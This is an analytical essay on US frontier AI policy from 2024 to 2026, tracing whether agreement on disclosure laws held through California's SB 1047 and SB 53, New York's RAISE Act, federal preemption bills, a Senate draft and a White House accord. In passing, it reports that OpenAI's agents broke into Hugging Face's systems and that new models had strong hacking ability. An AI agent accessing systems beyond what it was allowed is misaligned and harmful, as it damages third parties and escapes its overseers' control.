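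In the thirteen months since their essay appeared, the Asterisk writers seem not to have published any of the metrics they promised. Kapoor and Narayanan had separately planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents had crossed the ability thresholds needed for large real-world effects. They wrote that crossing these thresholds would put much more strain on their theory, though they did not think doing so would always be enough to cause such effects. The Golden Gate Institute for AI has also tried to get both sides to agree on cruxes and indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked readers to propose better cruxes than the ones it reported.

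Written predictions are easier to produce than shared metrics. Kapoor and Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2023 project had already designed a similar test of forecasting. An AI system and a team of ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions. The concerned group gave the AI a 33 percent chance of winning by 2030, and the skeptics gave it 19 percent. However, a win would have raised the typical concerned participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to only 26 percent, compared with 21 percent if the AI lost. The test would be a fair check on Kapoor and Narayanan's view of human abilities, but it would do little to settle the argument about extinction.

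Only a developer can measure how much faster its own researchers work with its unreleased models, whereas anyone can run a forecasting contest. Even if both camps agreed on how to measure this speedup, they might never see the result, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish it. The camps would have to persuade developers to publish it or get the law changed.

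## Whether the agreement held in legislation

Passing or changing an AI law means bargaining with governors, companies and other legislators, few of whom have spent weeks working out exactly why they disagree about AI risk. American politicians did enough of this bargaining between 2024 and 2026 to test the case for disclosure in practice. If optimists and pessimists really agreed on disclosure, it should have kept its support when stricter measures became possible. And if disclosure helps governments learn, the resulting reports should have affected what legislators did next.

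### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 divided people who later agreed about disclosure. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors, and remain able to shut a model down completely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

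Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He worried that it would hold back innovation and give the public false confidence, because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Supporters had relied on forecasts of catastrophe and opponents on forecasts of lost investment, and both had little evidence for them.

The expert study that Newsom then commissioned gave both men a way to try again. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and public computing. Weeks after the study appeared in June 2025, he rewrote the bill to follow its advice on transparency. He kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, along with its whistleblower rules, but left out the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. One version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

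The concessions worked. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, SB 53, and Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, credited the drafters with restraint. The policy analyst Anton Leicht writes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that "accelerationists", his word for those who want AI developed quickly with few limits, "shrugged and accepted" SB 53. This is weaker evidence of agreement than Anthropic's endorsement, because people who shrug at one law may well fight the next.

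The agreement on legislation came mostly from bargaining. The study cited what Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed about biological weapons, which may have helped persuade Newsom that the matter was urgent. But Wiener had wanted a law since 2024, and the main change since then was that he asked for less.

### New York's law and its sponsor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred the release of some dangerous models and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after legislators accepted amendments based on California's law, which removed the release rule and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

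Despite the compromise, a super PAC (a group that can spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates) paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors had launched the group, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that the group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Its stated objection was therefore to states making the rules, not to disclosure.

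Groups partly funded by Anthropic defended Bores. By the end of the race, pro-safety groups had spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him, according to Rogelberg. He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39 percent to 35 with most votes counted, the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported.

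Lasher was the favorite from the start, had $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg behind him, and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so the result was not clearly a win for the optimists' spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending was partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Bores had warned that it would frighten them off, but Illinois legislators added audits to their own law the same year.

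Leicht had expected super PACs to drive safety groups out of congressional offices, because those groups could never match the other side's spending everywhere. But by late June, the pro-safety side had outspent its opponents on the 2026 elections. AI groups had spent more than $50 million in total, with nearly $28 million from the pro-safety side and $22 million from its opponents. Leading the Future still had most of its money left, however, so Leicht's prediction may still come true.

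### The price of overriding the states

Many optimists wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Their first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The bill included no federal disclosure rules to replace the state ones it would have blocked. Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a version of the moratorium in the Senate, but several of his fellow Republicans opposed it. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the most determined opponents. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

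Supporters tried again that December to put the override in the annual defense bill. Congressional leaders left it out, and President Trump prepared an executive order instead, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025). The order could threaten states' funding but could not cancel their laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

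Ball and Leicht both favored a trade in which pessimists would accept an override of some state laws and optimists would accept federal safety rules for frontier developers. Leicht argued that the two camps should hurry because, as voters began to notice AI, politicians would write laws about jobs and children, and neither camp would have much influence over them. He doubted that putting SB 53 into federal law would satisfy the pessimists, who already had it in California, and thought they would want at least some light testing of models before release.

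In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it also required audits twice a year. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development specifically for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use AI.

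The draft's effect on existing disclosure laws would have been mixed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office, which said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Congress would have learned more about catastrophic risk. But the draft would have overridden California's training data law, so novelists would have lost even the vague summaries they had.

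House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change her mind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed loss of control but thought it overrode more protection than it provided. Industry groups objected too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which still called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

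Safety groups rejected a bill that would have required more disclosure than any state did, because it would also have stopped states from going further. They could still have wanted disclosure, but they valued the chance of stricter state laws more than the bill's two audits a year. Optimists who had hoped disclosure would satisfy these groups had reason to be disappointed.

In August, ARI proposed its own terms in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A company that met federal rules would automatically satisfy any state rule that was no stricter, but states could still demand more. Developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, which is close to what the two camps most need to know. The government could halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours before going to court, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed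 it. The expiry date is a real concession to optimists, but I doubt it would outweigh the power to halt their work.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a successor to his draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill requires transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and sets national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which suggests that someone would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

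Bargaining explains these House bills better than new evidence does. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the FRONTIER Act kept the draft's main elements.

### Restrictions before disclosure

The executive branch moved faster and in a different order. Trump had promised to free AI from government constraints, but by May 2026 his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change largely to the hacking ability of new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The government was changing its policy in response to disclosed evidence, much as supporters of disclosure had hoped, but Anthropic had published that evidence voluntarily.

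The resulting order, issued on June 2, set up voluntary reviews of new models but did not require companies to share information about them, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted. Yet that same month the government kept some of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials first said they would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the models' safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department partly restored access to one of them, Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By August, ARI was complaining that the administration regularly blocked releases based on criteria it had not specified.

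Washington imposed restrictions while Congress had still not required companies to disclose anything. Supporters of transparency mandates usually imagine disclosure coming first, with restrictions following if the evidence calls for them. This order of events also produced a new kind of agreement about transparency. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules it used to review models, and that a nonprofit sued to obtain them.

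### The Senate draft

In September the Senate took up a proposal much stronger than disclosure. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, who had championed the moratorium a year earlier, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged the decision in court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on aides and other unnamed sources, and says the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

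Public events made the bill urgent. That month a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LaCasse cites sources who said his resignation was the main motive for the bill. But Klobuchar had announced on July 30 that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026), so the resignation can only have sped up work already under way. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more likely reason for the wider change of mood. Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions about it, some of which OpenAI might already have answered under a good incident reporting law.

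OpenAI changed its position too. It had opposed SB 1047, and its president was helping to fund Leading the Future. On September 9 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would lobby Congress for mandatory safety requirements and would support global standards even if they slowed its models' progress. This was a large change, though a single national law might also spare OpenAI from stricter state laws.

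Some politicians wanted stronger measures. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) describes plans by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and a proposal by Representative Ro Khanna to certify new models and create criminal penalties for companies. Gold's sources nevertheless thought that only the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

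The deal stalled. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which summarizes reporting by Punchbowl, disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic, the developer best known for warning about AI, wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions that could stop its models. It may have had the events of June in mind.

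If the report is right, a preference for disclosure hindered a stronger measure, which is what pessimists fear. However, the report relies on secondhand accounts from unnamed sources, and a company can reasonably support strict rules in general without trusting a particular official to enforce them.

California went further on its own. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which directs a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes the shutdown requirement from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Legislators had cut outside assessment from SB 53 to get it passed, but brought it back within a year in SB 813.

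### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies that contained four commitments but no dates. Its task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The dates followed on December 3, after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

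By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

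The summer's incidents evidently shaped the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had accessed Hugging Face's systems in such a way.

The accord partly overlaps with Illinois's audit requirement and starts a year earlier, but it has no penalties. Optimists who distrust regulators may prefer it for that reason. A pessimist could reply that companies have given up little if they can hire their own auditors, keep the findings private and leave whenever they like.

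| Step | What mainly drove it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Forecasts of harm; its veto followed industry opposition | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Bargaining after the veto, helped by an expert study | In force |
| RAISE Act | Bargaining between legislators and the governor | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft | Bargaining over state laws | Superseded by the FRONTIER Act |
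| FRONTIER Act | The same bargaining | Introduced in July; not enacted |
| Senate draft | Public incidents and a resignation, added to earlier talks | Not enacted; talks reportedly stalled over Anthropic's objections |
| White House accord | Public incidents | Voluntary; first deadlines on December 31 |

The two federal bills have little time left, because any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

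No step in the table clearly resulted from a report required by law. This is partly because California will not publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027, and officials may also have learned things from confidential reports. But the evidence that led politicians to change policy in 2026 was disclosed voluntarily, through a company's announcement about Mythos, OpenAI's account of a break-in, and the public statements of an employee who had resigned.

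### Consensus, truce or an agreement among experts

There is a good case that the agreement held and grew. Three states passed disclosure laws after SB 1047 failed, and none has repealed one. In 2025 Cruz wanted to block state rules without offering anything in return, but in 2026 he was negotiating a bill with a duty of care. Both House proposals centered on disclosure and had sponsors from both parties. OpenAI came to support mandatory rules, and the candidate who beat Bores adopted his program.

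But much of the growth was in audits, duties of care and powers to block models, which disclosure was supposed to let the two camps postpone. This partly supports the optimists who predicted that disclosure would lead to stricter rules, though they were less right about the cause. They expected officials to use companies' reports to argue for such rules, but the pressure came mostly from events that would have alarmed people even without the reports.

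Others may see the agreement as only a modus vivendi, which each side kept while it needed to and which ended once the stakes rose. On this view, investors tolerated a weak law in California while it prevented something worse, then spent millions against the sponsor of a similar law in New York, and safety groups abandoned the agreement as soon as it threatened their chances in the states.

The dates don't fit this description very well, though. Investors launched Leading the Future a month before Newsom signed SB 53, and the House had passed its moratorium three months before the launch, so the two sides were never generally at peace. When the stakes rose most sharply, after July 2026, OpenAI moved towards mandatory rules. The description fits the investors best, since their side came close to blocking every state disclosure law in 2025, when it thought it had the votes.

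The agreement may also have existed mainly among experts. Ball, Kokotajlo and the Asterisk essayists had all thought hard about frontier AI, and few other people had. An NBC poll in March 2026 found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research poll. Much of the opposition to the June draft came from unions and consumer groups, which belong to neither camp, so no agreement between the two could bind them.

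Leicht's account of AI politics is the best version of this view, but he also predicted that warning shots would not be enough to win frontier safety rules. By September 2026, an incident and a resignation had led the Senate majority leader to negotiate over a power to block models, and Representative Bill Foster of Illinois said AI was one of the top issues his voters raised. No federal law has passed, however, which is consistent with Leicht's prediction.

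I think the agreement proved narrower than its supporters hoped. It began among experts, and by 2026 most legislators working on frontier AI accepted disclosure as a minimum. The camps never agreed on whether states or Congress should make the rules, or whether officials should be able to stop a release, and they have spent their money and political capital on those two questions.
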